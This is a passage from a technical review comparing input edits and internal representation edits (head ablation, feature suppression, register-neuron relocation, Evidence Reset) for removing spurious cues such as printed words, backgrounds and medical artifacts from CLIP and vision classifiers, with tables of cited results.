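The heads also respond to text that wasn't added as an attack. In ViT-B's highest-scoring head, the class token usually attended more to the image when it had a printed word on it. Some ordinary ImageNet images also produced high values, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags among them.

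They applied the same method to a version of CLIP for skin lesions, WhyLesionCLIP, after printing misleading diagnoses on the images. The recoveries on four datasets come to 0.88, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.31. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 points on one dataset and rose on the other three.

The main drawback is that the edited models recognise text poorly. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on a test of identifying photographed words from a short list of candidates. This drop is acceptable for a model that only has to recognise objects, but not for one that also has to read road signs or packaging.

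### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues' search needs labelled pictures because it measures accuracy after each step. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It trains a sparse dictionary on the attention layers in the last fifth of the network, with a separate encoder for each head so that every feature belongs to one head. It then scores each head by what its features respond to.

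A feature's clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate it most. The score is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because pictures of Siamese cats have similar vectors, and low for one that responds to lettering, because product labels, book covers and watermarks have little else in common. Liu and colleagues average the scores within each head and select the heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

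They also tried a text attribution score, which uses gradients to measure how much the printed part of an image contributes to each feature. This score requires adding text to unlabelled images and using a small labelled sample to set a threshold, so only the clarity score works without labels.

In the selected heads, the edit redirects all of the class token's attention to the class token itself, so the head still contributes to the output but adds nothing from the image patches. An optional gate applies the edit to a head only when its output for the current image is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. This gate resembles the reactive version of P-ClArC. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five CLIP models. The last column is for pictures to which an image generator added text, such as neon signs, billboards and engraved plates.

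| Edit | Clean | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues' set | PAINT | Varied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The label-free method did at least as well as Dyslexify on every set of attacked pictures. Its lead is smaller against Hufe and colleagues' own figures for Dyslexify, which came from a search with more data. Those figures average 70.7% on Materzyńska and colleagues' set and 72.2% on PAINT. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Materzyńska and colleagues' set.

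Accuracy on clean pictures fell by one point on average, but removing the heads chosen by the clarity score lowered it by 3.3 points in ViT-bigG. The gate cut this loss to 0.4 points but also reduced the gain under attack.

Liu and colleagues also switched off random heads from the same layers, in 20 draws for each model. On average, the effect on attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. But some draws helped a lot. In ViT-bigG, the best one gained 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from the clarity score, so a single random draw would be a poor control.

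The selected heads seem to respond to the shapes of letters more than to readable words. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letters, the attribution scores ranked the heads of ViT-B almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The clarity score is less reliable when the images used for scoring contain the same few words, because CLIP gives those images similar vectors and a text feature then looks as coherent as a feature for cats. With five different words on the scoring images, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the heads' measured effects in ViT-B fell from 0.61 to 0.17.

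Both head edits protect only the class token. Many systems that answer questions about pictures pass the patch tokens to a language model, and those tokens still contain the text. Liu and colleagues adapted their method to three families of such systems by zeroing the selected heads' entire output. Accuracy improved modestly in two families and not at all in the third.

### Gender in biographies

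Text classifiers also use shortcuts, and for them editing the input means deleting words. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations. A classifier can use the person's gender as a shortcut, since most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues introduced an internal edit called SHIFT and used it to remove gender from a classifier trained on some of these biographies. Every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier could learn either occupation or gender from the labels. SHIFT uses gradients to find the sparse features of the underlying language model that most affect the classifier. A person then reads text that activates each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to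 occupation. Features for female names or the word "she", for example, are irrelevant. Setting the irrelevant features to zero made the classifier much better at predicting occupation on biographies where gender and occupation were unrelated.

The person's judgement replaces a balanced training set, which is useful when nobody can collect one. The result then depends on how well that person understands the features. For example, a feature that is active on both "she" and "ward" would be hard to classify.

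The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark for autoencoders was developed from SHIFT. As Brzozowski and Chung describe it, the experimenter trains a classifier for one concept, such as profession, on data where it correlates with another, such as gender. The experimenter then zeroes the features identified with the unwanted concept and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A high score means the autoencoder has separated the two concepts well enough to remove one without damaging the other.

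Brzozowski and Chung used the benchmark to test a small change to autoencoder training, which ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that the feature adds. In the language model Pythia 160M, this change raised the score at every level of sparsity. In Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to about 110 active features per token, and the new method was better above that. The benefit of an ablation therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's training, even when the language model stays the same.

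De-Arteaga and colleagues edited the input by deleting first names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the biographies. This reduced but did not eliminate the difference in how often the classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation, because other words in a biography also correlate with gender.

We can't calculate a recovery gap from these results, because De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited text for all 28 occupations, while SHIFT edits an existing classifier for two occupations. The underlying models and the measures of success also differ. A fair comparison would require deleting the same words from the biographies given to SHIFT's classifier and keeping its weights fixed.

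### Whether another autoencoder finds the same feature

The "graffiti feature" depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier, because the autoencoder starts training from random weights and a different start produces a different dictionary. Li tested whether switching off a feature from one dictionary has the same effect as switching off its closest counterpart from another.

Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each autoencoder. Li then matched each sampled feature with one in each of the other four autoencoders from the same setting, choosing matches that made the features' directions as similar as possible overall. Li switched off each feature and its match separately, keeping the reconstruction error, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A removal counted as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was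 at most half the size of the change from switching off the original feature. DINOv2 and SigLIP in the table are vision transformers.

| Encoder and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that carried over | Features that carried over to all four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
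| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

The matches do mean something, because none of the removals carried over when Li shuffled the matches. But a similar direction is not enough, since two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. Li measures the disagreement at the edited layer as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across the image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have equal strength and nearly identical directions (c = 0.98), but their activations agree less closely (ρ = 0.8), the disagreement is 2 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.43. The limit is 0.25, so this removal would probably not carry over. Predictions from this formula were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, which makes it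 a cheap first check.

Li tried replacing each match with a weighted combination of features from the second autoencoder, since it might have divided the original feature among several of its own. This raised the number of successes only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favourable setting.

Li sampled these features without asking what they represented, and features for a strong, common mark may be more stable than average. Even so, a successful ablation shows that removing that particular vector helps, but not that the network stores the shortcut as a single unit or that another autoencoder would have a matching feature. It therefore makes sense to repeat the whole procedure with several autoencoders, selecting the features anew each time, and to report how much the recovery varies, since it may be stable even if the individual features are not.

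Attention heads are easier to name because they are part of the network itself. When Liu and colleagues retrained their dictionaries for ViT-B from two more random starts, the head rankings correlated at 0.989 or higher, and the method selected the same heads each time.

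## Studies that edit both the input and the representation

Most studies of repairs test only an input edit or only an internal one. Hufe and colleagues list fine-tuning, a learned projection, Defense-Prefix and sparse autoencoders as earlier defences of CLIP against written words, and none of these edits the picture. Their own study is one of the few that apply both edits to the same trained network, and they found that blurring the words recovered more accuracy than switching off attention heads.

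Three other studies edit both the input and the representation, and their results conflict. In CLIP, the two edits were almost equally effective against written words. In aircraft recognition, the input edit had a far larger effect. On five datasets with deliberately biased training sets, the representation edit usually did better. The representation edits differed greatly in how much they removed, which probably explains much of the conflict.

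### Covering a word inside CLIP

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens grow into vectors much longer than the rest. Darcet and colleagues reported this in 2024 and found that these outlier tokens usually lie in plain areas, such as an empty background. An outlier token loses information about its own patch and holds information about the whole image instead. In DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on an outlier token predicted the correct ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image.

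In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers to a handful of neurons in the small networks that process each token separately. They called these register neurons because the outlier tokens seem to work like the registers in which a processor stores values. To find the neurons, they ran the model on a set of images and noted every token whose length exceeded a threshold. They then averaged each neuron's activation over those tokens, considering only layers before the outliers appear, and kept the neurons with the highest averages. Ten neurons were enough in one 12-layer version of CLIP.

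These register neurons control where the outliers form. When Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to chosen tokens and set its activation to zero everywhere else, the outliers appeared at those tokens. Doing the same with randomly selected neurons did not move the outliers, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. Zeroing the register neurons without moving their activations lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model's performance depends on having the outliers somewhere.

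Since a token that becomes an outlier loses its local information, moving outliers onto a written word should hide the word. Jiang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's CLIP on the RTA-100 photographs. They used a text recognition program to find the largest area of text in each picture. For the internal edit, they moved the outliers to the patches covering that area. For the input edit, they filled the area with its average pixel value. After each edit, they compared CLIP's vector for the picture with its vectors for the object's name and the misleading word.

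| Edit | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Text area filled in the picture | 7.6% |
| Outliers moved onto the text patches | 7.5% |

The difference between the edits is about one picture in a thousand. We can't calculate an exact recovery because these photographs have no versions without the words. If CLIP never preferred the wrong name on such versions, both edits would have a recovery of 0.85. If it sometimes did, the true recoveries would be higher, but the recovery gap would still be close to zero.

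The internal edit and the input edit both rely on a text recognition program to locate the word. If the program misses a word, neither edit can hide it, which may be one reason the two failure rates are so similar. Switching off attention heads, as Hufe and colleagues did, avoids having to find the word in each new picture.

Jiang and colleagues point out that their edit changes only about 0.02% of the neurons, while the input edit masks about 10% of the picture. But those neurons' activations are so high that they wipe out most of what the affected tokens encode, so the edit is much larger than the number of neurons suggests. It also acts early in the network, probably before the class token has collected much information about the word, since in Hufe and colleagues' models this happened mainly in the later layers.

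The attack test has no control in which either edit covers a random part of the picture, and it does not measure whether the edits do harm on pictures without misleading words. In a separate test, moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image left zero-shot ImageNet accuracy unchanged, at 71.3% in one model and 76.4% in another. Moving outliers therefore seems harmless in itself, but moving them onto part of an object would presumably hide that part, as painting over it would.

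### Removing evidence for an aircraft

Sharma's aircraft study removes genuine evidence instead of a spurious mark, so a successful edit makes the classifier worse. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, was trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft and was correct on 92.2% of the test images. Its last feature stage produces a vector of 768 numbers at each position of a 7 by 7 grid. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on these vectors and chose eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

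Sharma tested input and internal edits on the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. The input edits blurred either the patch alone or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it. The internal edits set the feature to zero either at the position where it was most active or at all 49 positions. The controls blurred a random region of the same image or suppressed a random feature. The table gives the average drop in the correct class's logit and the share of predictions that changed.

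| Edit | Logit drop | Logit drop, random control | Predictions changed | Predictions changed, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the larger region lowered the logit 46 times as much as suppressing the feature everywhere, and it changed 88 of the 400 predictions. But the blur degrades everything in up to nine of the 49 patches, including any other aircraft parts there, while suppression removes only one of 8,192 features.

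Blurring one patch and suppressing the feature at one position are closer in extent, but the blur still lowered the logit about 70 times as much (0.478 compared with 0.007). Blurring one patch lowered the feature's activation at that position by 0.310 on average, while blurring the larger region lowered it by 1.578. Activations can't be negative, so the feature's average activation must have started at 1.578 or higher. Suppressing the feature therefore removed at least five times as much of it as blurring one patch did, so nearly all of that blur's effect on the logit must have come through other features or other positions.

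The layer's position in the network also weakens the local edit. The network averages the activations over all 49 positions right after this layer, so a change at one position reaches the classifier at one forty-ninth of its strength. Blurring pixels can change the activations at many positions, because each activation depends on a large area of the image.

For single features, the size of the blur's effect did not predict the size of the internal edit's effect. One feature responded mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism. Blurring the region around them had the largest effect of the eight features, lowering the logit by 5.846 and changing 27 of 50 predictions. Suppressing that feature everywhere had the smallest effect, lowering the logit by 0.012. The feature therefore locates an important part of the picture, but the classifier hardly depends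 on the feature itself.

Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over many features and positions. This is plausible for a task with so many useful cues. Sharma also chose the features because they were recognisable, without testing their influence. A classifier might need far fewer features to detect a watermark that always looks the same. One network and eight hand-picked features are too few to show how often a single feature carries a shortcut.

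### Reducing disparities between groups

The largest comparison, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), covers five datasets and two kinds of network, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. In the training data, an irrelevant attribute usually predicted the label. In the CelebA training set, for instance, 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men.

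| Dataset | Task | Irrelevant attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair or not | Gender |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs or not | Sex |
| Waterbirds (composite photographs) | Water bird or land bird | Background |
| Camelyon17 (lymph node tissue) | Tumour or not | Medical centre |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | Melanoma or mole | Source of the image |

The test sets contained equal numbers of each combination of label and attribute. The researchers measured disparity, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of these four groups. They trained four networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and averaged the results.

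They chose where to edit by applying the earlier method to each image separately. This method compares region rankings from three networks: the tested one, a balanced one and one that predicts the attribute. They subtracted what the balanced network's ranking predicts from both the tested network's ranking and the attribute network's ranking. Regions where the two remainders agree form the shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the attribute and balanced networks gives a task map. An edit can use an image's own maps or maps averaged over images with a similar pattern (called group maps in the tables below).

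For the input edit, the researchers divided each image into 256 regions and masked the 32 with the highest values on the shortcut map, avoiding the 32 highest on the task map. For comparison, they also masked the top task regions or 32 random regions. The table shows the reduction in disparity in percentage points, so a negative number means the disparity grew. The last two columns use group maps.

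| Dataset and network | Disparity before | Shortcut regions, group maps | Shortcut regions, image's own map | Task regions | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet | 27.6 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −42.2 | −10.9 |
| CelebA, ViT | 23.7 | −4.4 | −3.1 | −50.7 | −8.8 |
| CheXpert, ResNet | 41.4 | 5.9 | 11.8 | −5.4 | 5.7 |
| CheXpert, ViT | 36.9 | 7.3 | −3.2 | −21.4 | −23.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet | 24.2 | −1.7 | −7.4 | −58.8 | −35.1 |
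| Waterbirds, ViT | 41.6 | −0.9 | −4.1 | −40.3 | −12.3 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 39.8 | −9.7 | −4.1 | −14.6 | −1.9 |
| Camelyon17, ViT | 31.6 | −7.9 | −8.3 | −11.8 | −4.3 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet | 25.0 | −2.2 | −6.4 | −6.7 | −15.2 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT | 38.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Masking the shortcut regions did not reliably reduce disparity; with group maps, disparity fell in three of the ten rows and rose in seven. Masking itself may be partly responsible, since random masks usually increased disparity too. When Achara and colleagues repeated the experiment with a finer grid, random masking lowered the accuracy of the Camelyon17 ResNets by about 24 points, compared with 6 on the coarser grid. Many small masked patches seem to disrupt a network more than a few large ones. The random masks are an imperfect control, though, because they could cover task regions, which the shortcut masks mostly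 avoided.

The shortcut maps give a region a high value when both networks rank it higher than expected, but also when both rank it lower. Some of the 32 masked regions may therefore have been places that neither network used much.

The internal edit multiplies the activations at each position by

(1 − s)(1 + t)

where s comes from the shortcut map and t from the task map. The researchers first remove the overlap between the two maps and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. At a position with s = 0.5 and t = 0.4, the activations are multiplied by 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Setting t to zero everywhere gives suppression alone, and setting s to zero gives amplification alone. In the ResNets, the edit applies to the last two stages. In the transformers, it applies in all 12 layers to the value vectors, which hold what attention copies from each patch.

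Amplification strengthens the evidence that competes with the shortcut but leaves the shortcut in place. Suppression weakens the shortcut itself, so it is the fair comparison with masking. Each cell in the next table gives two reductions in disparity, first with group maps and then with the image's own maps.

| Dataset and network | Suppression alone | Amplification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
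| CelebA, ResNet | 5.8 / 6.3 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 7.7 / 5.3 |
| CelebA, ViT | 1.4 / 3.7 | 2.8 / −0.2 | 4.0 / 3.1 |
| CheXpert, ResNet | −1.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 4.0 | 0.1 / 5.2 |
| CheXpert, ViT | 13.8 / 12.7 | −3.1 / −2.1 | 12.8 / 6.5 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet | 5.2 / 3.2 | 2.8 / −0.2 | 5.4 / 0.6 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 5.2 / −2.1 | 6.5 / 2.7 | 9.7 / 3.4 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | −0.7 / −1.0 | 4.3 / 2.9 | 3.5 / 3.2 |
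| Camelyon17, ViT | 1.7 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.4 | 3.1 / 1.8 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet | −0.5 / 0.0 | 0.9 / −0.2 | 1.0 / −0.5 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT | −1.2 / 1.6 | 6.4 / 5.2 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
| Average | 3.0 / 2.5 | 2.7 / 1.4 | 5.5 / 3.6 |

With group maps, the combined edit reduced disparity in all ten rows and slightly raised overall accuracy in each. Amplification accounted for about half of its average benefit. Suppression alone reduced disparity by 3.0 points on average, while masking the regions chosen from the same kind of map increased it by 1.1. Suppression did better than masking in eight of the ten rows.

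Suppression helped on faces, birds and the X-ray transformers but did little for tissue samples and skin lesions, where most of the improvement came from amplification. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in those two datasets is a difference in staining, colour calibration or resolution. These differences affect the whole image, so weakening a few positions can't remove them.

The location of the edit mattered. Shuffling each image's shortcut map before suppression increased disparity by 1.6 points on average, and suppressing the task regions increased it by 8 to 40 points. But many of the improvements are small compared with the variation between networks. For the CelebA transformers, the combined edit reduced disparity by 4.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.4.

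The comparison also gives the internal edit one advantage. Achara and colleagues tried the edit at several depths and on different parts of the transformer, then kept the versions with the best average performance on the same test images used for the main results. They did no comparable search for the masks.

None of these edits came close to matching training on balanced data, which gave disparities about 22 points smaller on average. The combined edit closed roughly a quarter of that difference. Recomputing the maps and suppressing again, for five rounds in total, helped further in some cases. The reduction grew from 9.7 to 17.7 points in the Waterbirds transformers, but in the CheXpert ResNets a reduction of 0.1 points became an increase of 6.2.

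### Comparisons on real artifacts

Very few studies compare both edits on a fixed classifier using marks that were already in the images. The clearest example for medical artifacts is *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023). It divides ISIC 2019 so that rulers, ink, coloured patches, dark corners and other artifacts are strongly linked to the diagnosis in the training images, and the link is reversed in the test images. A classifier that relied on these artifacts would therefore do badly on the test images.

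Their input edit, NoiseCrop, replaces everything outside the lesion with random noise. Their internal edit starts with a person marking points on the lesion and points on the artifacts. Each channel of the last feature layer then gets a score:

score = α × (sum of its activations at the lesion points) − (1 − α) × (sum at the artifact points)

The edit keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores for that image and sets the rest to zero. The table gives the average AUC over five training runs.

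| Edit | Information needed for each image | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.4 |
| NoiseCrop | Full outline of the lesion | 72.7 |
| Channels off | One point on the lesion, one on the background | 68.2 |
| Channels off | 20 points on the lesion, 20 on the background | 73.3 |
| Channels off | 20 points on the lesion, 20 on artifacts | 75.0 |

The best internal edit scored 2.3 points higher than NoiseCrop, but this is close to a tie because NoiseCrop's standard deviation was 3.1 points. The internal edit was also given the locations of the artifacts. When it was given background locations instead, its lead was only 0.6 points. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the noise itself hurts performance because the classifier never saw such backgrounds in training. NoiseCrop also discards the healthy skin around the lesion, which can be useful for diagnosis. Replacing only the rulers and ink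 would have been a stronger baseline.

Other studies seem comparable but retrain part of the network. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) masked the background of bird photographs either in the image or in the network's final features. They kept the main part of each network fixed but trained a new last layer for each kind of masking. The table shows percentage accuracy at identifying 200 species against misleading backgrounds.

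| Network | No mask | Image masked, original last layer | Image masked, new last layer | Features masked, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 66.0 | 68.5 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ViT-B | 76.6 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 76.6 |

For the ConvNeXt, masking the image raised accuracy by 14 points with a new last layer but by less than 3 with the original one. Most of the gain therefore came from retraining, and a comparison that ignored this would greatly overstate how much masking helps a fixed classifier. For the transformer, masking the final features did not improve accuracy even with retraining, probably because attention had already mixed information about the background into the bird's tokens.

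Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, study a real medical artifact, the drainage tube in chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Doctors use the tube to treat the condition, so a network can predict the diagnosis from the tube. A network that masked the image before its second stage had a worst-group AUC of 65.9%, compared with 48.1% for one that masked deep features. But the two networks were trained separately, which may explain part of the difference.

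### How much each internal edit removes

The input and internal edits had similar effects when the internal edit was large and used the mark's location. Jiang and colleagues removed most of the information from every token covering the word, and Bissoto and colleagues switched off 90% of the channels. Sharma's internal edit removed only one feature out of thousands, and the input edit had a much larger effect. Hufe and colleagues switched off up to a tenth of the heads, and their results lie in between.

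Achara and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern, since their internal edit only weakened many positions but usually did better than a mask that removed regions completely. However, they measured disparity rather than recovery, and their masks did a lot of damage. The pattern also comes from only a few studies, which used different networks, pictures and measures, so the size of the edit may not be the only reason for the differences.

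A small recovery gap is weak evidence about how a network encodes a mark, because an edit that removes nearly everything at the mark's location leaves little or no gap if it acts before the information spreads. The same is true of whole-state replacement.

A more informative experiment would use one network and one set of pictures and enlarge the internal edit in steps, from one feature to a group of related features to everything at the mark's position. Sharma proposes removing groups of features as a next step. Wang and Lu instead vary the depth of the edit, replacing the activations at the cue's position in one layer after another.

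## Finding the depth at which a local internal edit stops working

An edit that changes only the activations at a mark's position can work in the early layers, but it fails once the network has copied the relevant information elsewhere. Wang and Lu measured the depth at which this happens in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They removed the backgrounds from pictures of birds and cars, and also removed objects pasted beside the cars. Most of these cues are much larger than a copyright tag or a ruler, so the depths may differ for small marks.

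### Replacing the cue's activations one layer at a time

Wang and Lu start with an image and a reference image that shows the same bird or car without the original cue. They run the classifier on both and save the activations at every layer. Then, in the run on the original image, they replace the activations at the cue's position in one layer with those saved from the reference. The later layers finish the computation from this mixture. Wang and Lu repeat this for each layer, starting from the two unaltered runs each time so that the replacements don't accumulate. They make the replacement at 17 points in the ResNet and 13 in the transformer.

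Their score for each layer is called withdrawability:

withdrawability = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit after input removal)

All three logits are for the class that the network predicted for the original image, and "input removal" means classifying the reference image. Suppose the original logit is 8 and input removal lowers it to 3. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the logit to 4, the withdrawability there is (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 0.8. If a replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, the withdrawability is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The score measures how much of the input edit's effect the replacement reproduces, not whether the new answer is correct.

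In a standard vision transformer, the score must start near 1 and end at 0. Before the first block, the tokens have not exchanged any information, so replacing the cue's tokens is almost the same as editing the picture. After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token, which the replacement never changes. The experiment therefore measures only how early the score falls.

ResNet-50 has no such guarantee. It averages the activations over a 7 by 7 grid before computing the logits, so the score after the last block is the share of the logit difference that comes from the cue's positions. Suppose a background covers 40 of the 49 positions and the score is 0.2. The nine positions showing the bird then account for 80% of the difference, or about 18 times as much per position as the background. That would be a surprising result for such a large cue and deserves an independent check,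 although it is possible because each position at that depth receives information from a large part of the picture.

### Locality usually falls first

Wang and Lu also measure whether the difference between the two runs is still concentrated where the cue was. At each position, they take the length of the vector between the original and reference activations. Then

locality = total difference at the cue's positions / total difference at all positions

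If the differences add up to 9 at the cue's positions and 1 elsewhere, the locality is 0.9. If they add up to 4 and 12 at a later layer, the locality there is 0.25. For a transformer, the total includes the class token.

The paper counts locality as having fallen once it stays at or below half its initial value for two layers in a row. It counts local control as lost, which it calls "evidence lock-in", once withdrawability stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row. Depth runs from 0 at the first replacement point to 1 at the last.

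| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Local control lost | Median depth of loss | Middle half of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57–0.75 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54–0.71 |

In the transformer, a depth of 0.57 is around the seventh of the twelve blocks. This roughly agrees with Hufe and colleagues' finding that information about a written word reaches CLIP's class token mainly in the second half of the network. The medians were similar on Spawrious and ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with interchangeable backgrounds, where they ranged from 0.60 to 0.67.

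The order of the two events suggests that in some layers, information about the cue has spread but an edit at its original position still works. Later layers may not use the copies, or may still depend on the original as well. But the definitions also favour this order, because locality has to fall only by half, whereas withdrawability has to fall to 0.20. If both curves had the same shape, locality would cross its threshold first. Changing the withdrawability threshold to 0.10 or 0.30 left the share of images where locality fell first at about 84%, which is reassuring, but a test with the same threshold for both scores would be more convincing.

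Locality also depends on the size of the cue. If the difference is spread evenly over the picture, locality is 0.8 for a background that covers 80% of the positions and 0.02 for a watermark that covers 2%. The same locality can therefore mean very different things for the two cues.

### How much the measured depth depends on the method

The exact depth of loss depends on the experimenter's choice of withdrawability threshold and replacement area. The median depth across both datasets and both networks was 0.69 with a threshold of 0.10 and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.30. Replacing a larger area moved the loss to later layers, as expected, since a larger area captures more of the information that has spread. The loss remained common even with the largest areas tested.

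Changing the reference image mattered less. Wang and Lu compared two ways of choosing the new background for 2,312 images. If a local edit stopped working early in the network with one kind of reference, it tended to stop early with the other too (rank correlation 0.79). But for about 40% of the images, the two stopping depths differed by more than a tenth of the network's depth.

Replacing random regions did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that the result is specific to the cue. But this control is weak for backgrounds, because a background that fills more than half the image leaves no room for a separate region of equal size. Wang and Lu leave those images out of the comparison, so the control mainly tests the smaller cues.

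About 10% of the image and cue pairs did not follow the usual course. In 6.8%, the local edit kept working at every layer, and in 3.3% the score fell below the threshold only briefly. A further 6.3% lost local control so early that there was no usable layer before the loss. Such early loss was more common with small, localised cues, so we might expect fewer layers where a local edit works when the cue is a watermark. These percentages cover only the pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the predicted class's logit, about half of the candidates.

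### A repair that chooses its own layer

Like whole-state replacement, this procedure needs the reference image, so it isn't a practical repair. Wang and Lu therefore trained a repair, Evidence Reset, that needs only the original image and a mask showing where the cue is. They kept the classifier's weights fixed.

A small network takes the image and the mask and selects either a layer to edit or no edit. If it selects a layer, the classifier runs up to that layer, and the repair deletes the activations at the cue's position. A second small network replaces them with its prediction, based on the surrounding activations, of what the classifier would have computed there without the cue. The later layers run on the result.

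To teach the first network which layer to choose, Wang and Lu ran the full procedure on the training images. For each image, they picked the layer before the loss of control with the highest value of

(1 − locality) × withdrawability

Suppose an early layer has a locality of 0.9 and a withdrawability of 0.95, a middle layer has 0.4 and 0.8, and a late layer has 0.2 and 0.25. Their values are 0.095, 0.48 and 0.20, so the middle layer is the target. At very early layers, the second network has little context from which to fill the gap, and at late layers the edit hardly affects the output. Oddly, under the paper's rules, an image on which the edit works at every layer counts as an example of when to make no edit.

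The second network is trained on the pairs of original and reference images to match the reference activations, match the classifier's prediction for the reference image, and give the correct label.

The table compares the repair with input removal, with results averaged over the two classifiers. "Matching cue" is accuracy on images where the background agrees with the label. In UrbanCars, the second object must also agree.

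| Repair | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, matching cue | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, matching cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| Input removal | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

By these figures, input removal restored a little over half as many points as Evidence Reset on each dataset. We can't calculate the recoveries without the worst-group accuracy on clean counterparts, but the recovery gap would be negative.

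Two details make the gains less certain. In a separate test of inaccurate masks, Wang and Lu report that the reset with correct masks had a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% on Waterbirds, not the 93.8% reported elsewhere, and they do not explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, the reset was no better than input removal on that dataset. The repair also depends on an accurate mask. In the same test, when scattered holes removed 40% of the mask's area, accuracy fell to 70.7%, which is worse than making no repair.

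The UrbanCars results after a repair are averages of separate background and object tests, each with groups formed without regard to the other cue. The untreated figure of 47.7% uses a stricter division into eight groups by car, background and object. On those eight groups, resetting only the background gave 68.1%, only the object 65.8%, and the background and then the object 80.1%. The table therefore overstates the gain from repairing a single cue, but the comparison between the reset and input removal is unaffected.

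### Results at different depths

Wang and Lu also applied the reset at one fixed layer for all images, and repeated this at several depths. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

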